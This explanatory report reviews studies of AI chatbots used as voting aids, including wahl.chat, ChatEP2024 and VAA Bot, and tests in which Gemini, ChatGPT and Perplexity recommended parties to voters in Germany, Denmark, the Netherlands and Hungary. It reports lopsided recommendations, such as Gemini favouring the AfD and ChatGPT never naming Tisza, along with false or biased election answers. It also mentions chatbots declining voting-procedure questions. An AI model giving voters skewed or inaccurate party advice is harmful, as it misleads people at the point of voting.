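Nobody seems to have measured whether wahl.chat's users learned anything from it or voted differently because of it. But researchers have tested similar purpose-built chatbots on voters, and others have asked general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to pick a party. The tests of purpose-built chatbots are more relevant, because wahl.chat describes positions and leaves the choice to the user.

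### What users liked and what they distrusted

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatEP2024, a chatbot that 331 people in Germany tried in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Users could first ask open questions. They then chose parties and topics and responded to up to ten statements, much as in the Wahl-O-Mat, but they could also type a reason or ask what something meant. At the end, the chatbot ranked the parties. It ran on GPT-4o, like wahl.chat, but it was not given manifesto passages, so its answers came from the model's training.

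Participants gave it a median usability score of 84 out of 100, and most would have used it again. In follow-up interviews with ten of them, one compared the Wahl-O-Mat's results to "a wall of text", and another admitted to only ever looking at the percentages. They preferred the chatbot's short answers and liked being able to ask for an explanation at any point. wahl.chat works similarly, so this praise probably applies to it too. Some also said that the chatbot made them think about why they were for or against something. That is less likely with wahl.chat, which doesn't ask users for their views.

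Many interviewees distrusted chatbots in general, often because ChatGPT had given them false information. All but one wanted to see references, and one interviewee suggested that an independent company should check the tool and certify that it was neutral. wahl.chat's links meet the wish for references.

In practice, the interviewees were less sceptical. None could recall a false or biased statement from ChatEP2024. One, who had a negative view of AI, accepted its recommendations without question until reminded that the tool might be wrong. In the survey, 56% of participants rated its accuracy at least six out of seven, but this was only their impression. Users of wahl.chat may have been just as trusting, although about a quarter of its answers in the Dortmund test deviated from the parties' own.

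About one participant in nine thought that ChatEP2024 presented some parties more favourably than others. Each step to the right on an eleven-point left-right scale went with 32% higher odds of reporting more bias, or about four times the odds over five steps. The sample leaned left, with twice as much support for the Greens as in the election, so a more typical group of voters would probably have reported more bias. These perceptions don't show whether the chatbot was biased.

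### What users learned

Participants in the ChatEP2024 study felt they understood the political landscape better afterwards. Those with no more than a high-school education had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain as those with a master's degree or higher. But Zhu and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on participants' own estimates of what they had learned.

The experiments on "VAA Bot", a voting advice application (VAA), offer better evidence. Like wahl.chat, the bot uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer from official party documents. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports that, in three experiments aimed at young adults, the bot improved participants' knowledge of where parties stand. The full title adds that it does "not change party evaluations", but the abstract reports "weaker effects" on evaluations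 and on vote preferences.

Because these experiments used a very similar method, it is plausible that wahl.chat's users learned something too. That makes its errors more serious, since users could also have learned false claims, such as that the FDP opposes new gas heating. But if correct information about parties has little effect on how people rate them, a few wrong answers are unlikely to have changed many votes.

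Macdonald (2026), in an article for the University of Toronto, describes what seems to be the same project but gives a different impression of its results. Sevi, who leads the team, says that "issues do matter" to voters, contrary to a long literature on party loyalty. This statement fits the abstract's cautious wording better than it fits the title.

Tools that calculate how well a user matches each party may have more influence. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* reports two experiments during the 2024 British general election in which users of conventional voting advice applications shifted their party preferences towards the advice they received. wahl.chat gives no such advice, so its effect on votes was probably closer to that of the VAA Bot.

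Michel Schimpf defended wahl.chat by comparing it with the other sources that voters use. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher made a similar comparison in an experiment. They randomly assigned California voters to a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or to a conventional digital voter guide, and asked them about the state's November 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot users were better at answering in-depth questions.

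This supports the idea that a chatbot can make a long document easier to use. But BallotBot's task was much simpler than wahl.chat's, because an official guide explains what each ballot measure would do, while party manifestos often leave things out.

A second American experiment, with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, tested a chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. Users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, according to Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). wahl.chat might have had similar effects, but American voters mostly choose between two parties, while a German user comparing five manifestos has no single opposing party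 to feel warmer towards.

### When a chatbot picks the party

General-purpose chatbots will often recommend a party if a user insists. Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini with data from 6,022 German voters, who had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini chose a party for each voter from these numbers alone.

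For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated how close each voter was to each party, using experts' estimates of the parties' positions:

closeness = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + w₃ × |x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position, and w is the importance of the issue to the voter. Perfect agreement gives zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. An invented voter and two invented parties show how it works:

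| Issue | Voter's position | Importance | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Immigration | 9 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Climate and growth | 6 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Party A scores −(3 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 3) = −14. Party B agrees with the voter exactly on two issues but is four points away on immigration, which matters most to this voter, so it scores −(5 × 4) = −20. The formula therefore recommends Party A. If all three issues counted equally, Party B would win with a score of −4 to Party A's −5.

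Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. For just over half of voters, its choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The average gain was largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, whose votes had matched their views less well.

The 12% figure makes Gemini look better than it should, because it compares Gemini with votes that people may have cast for reasons unrelated to these three issues. The formula would have left nobody worse off, since it defines the best match. By this standard, a simple calculator works better than the language model for voters willing to put numbers on their views. The case for using the model depends on people who would never fill in a questionnaire.

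Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% for the formula. Most of the additional recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the CDU or the FDP. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the exercise, 85% of voters got the same party and the totals for each party barely changed, so the difference was not due to chance.

No individual voter could have noticed this tilt, because a CDU supporter who gets the AfD as an answer sees only that one plausible result. But Gemini was choosing parties for voters and had no manifestos to work from, so the tilt is not evidence about wahl.chat.

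Tests in three other countries also found lopsided recommendations:

- The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which several models advised fictitious Danish voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers to a voting quiz.
- The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the national election of October 2025 and published the results in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). It used 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025).
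- Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by a European civil rights group, covers ChatGPT and Gemini before Hungary's 2026 election. The researchers gave them sets of views that exactly matched a party's positions.

| Test | Named often | Named rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Saproza, Germany | AfD | Left Party, BSW |
| University of Copenhagen, Denmark | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre and Denmark Democrats, by some models |
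| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Netherlands | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK |
| Liberties, Hungary | DK, by ChatGPT | Tisza |

In the Dutch test, either the far-right PVV or the left-green GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% and 25%. The test used equal numbers of profiles for every party, so these two should have come first far less often. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*, which carries the Dutch text of the warning, lists the four parties that almost never came first.

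The Hungarian results are the most striking, although each percentage is based on only ten runs. When the views given to the chatbots matched those of Tisza, then the main opposition party, ChatGPT never recommended it and Gemini did so once. Gemini always recognised the views of Fidesz, then the governing party. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon's summary of the full study, notes that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, but doesn't claim that chatbots affected the result.

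These results don't show a general lean to the left. The Danish models placed themselves in the centre or left of centre when asked for their own opinions, yet they recommended the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Uneven knowledge of the parties is a more likely explanation. Atkinson and Saproza suggest the AfD may be better represented in Gemini's training data because the party gets so much attention. In Hungary, every answer to the Tisza profile discussed parties that weren't standing, which suggests the chatbots' information was out of date.

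wahl.chat is less exposed to this problem because its developers load current manifestos and its users choose which parties to ask about. A newer test from the Hungarian campaign would be a poor guide to its accuracy, whereas an older German one bears directly on one of its features. In January 2025, Weinmann and Allen (2025), in *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, put 22 questions in German and English to six chatbots for Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation. One of the six was Perplexity, the search service that wahl.chat uses for its optional assessments of party plans.

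Perplexity did worst on voting procedure, with 10 false or misleading answers out of 30. Gemini and Copilot declined to answer these questions. Weinmann and Allen rated 12 of Perplexity's 14 answers on political topics as biased, many because they left out the Left Party and the BSW. Their questions to Perplexity covered different things and did not include wahl.chat's instructions, so wahl.chat's assessments may have been better. Still, the results are a reason to trust those assessments less than answers that come from a manifesto.

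Weinmann and Allen used the label "biased" broadly in this test. They also applied it when chatbots suggested the Greens or the SPD to a voter worried about climate change. Naming the Greens could simply reflect the priority the party gives to the issue, though a voter with the same worry might prefer another party's solution.

### Whether voters should rely on such tools

Supporters of AI voting aids point to people existing tools don't reach. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* argues that party platforms are hard to use without prior knowledge, and that conventional voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can adapt to what a person knows and answer almost any question without judgement, and many people already have one at hand.

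The studies support only part of this argument. They suggest that less educated and less interested voters benefit more from using a chatbot, but not that these voters will seek one out. In the ChatEP2024 study, 88% of participants had already used the Wahl-O-Mat. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a Dutch survey in which 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. A specialised website such as wahl.chat also has to attract visitors, unlike a chatbot that people already use every day.

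The Dortmund researchers told TU Dortmund that open questions let users go deeper into a topic than the Wahl-O-Mat does, which could make party programmes more transparent. But they consider the tools not yet reliable enough because of the contradictory answers, and Emmanuel Müller called for "certification and assurance of AI applications". Zhu and colleagues also recommend outside audits and suggest certification by auditors or electoral commissions.

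Certification would be harder for a chatbot than for a fixed questionnaire. Since some of the Dortmund findings no longer held a week later, a certificate from early February might no longer have applied to the tool people used just before the vote. Certifiers would have to repeat their tests throughout the campaign. They would also have to decide how many errors are acceptable, which Müller did not specify.

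Weinmann and Allen want companies either to stop their chatbots from answering political questions or to follow the European Commission's election guidelines in full. Simon would allow personalised voting advice only from systems that meet high standards of accuracy and consistency, and wants the rest to send users to official sites or trusted voting advice applications. Both proposals are aimed at general-purpose chatbots. If wahl.chat had to stop answering political questions, users would lose the whole tool, including its correct answers and links to manifestos.

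*Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026) discusses press reports that unchecked AI voting aids for the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026 had given false information and even recommended parties that weren't standing. The operator of one such tool, keus.nl, took it offline. Heerma, the interior minister, wrote that the answers of such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions, because language models work from patterns in their training data and not from validated information or local programmes. wahl.chat does supply its model with party programmes, so this explanation fits it poorly, but the Dortmund results show that supplying them isn't enough to make the answers reliable.

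Heerma also wrote that no Dutch authority had the power to act against an unreliable AI voting aid. The minister pointed to the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for systems for influencing how people vote, classing them as high-risk. It is unclear whether the Act would cover wahl.chat, because a chatbot that only reports positions fits this description less easily than one that recommends a party. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Liberties.
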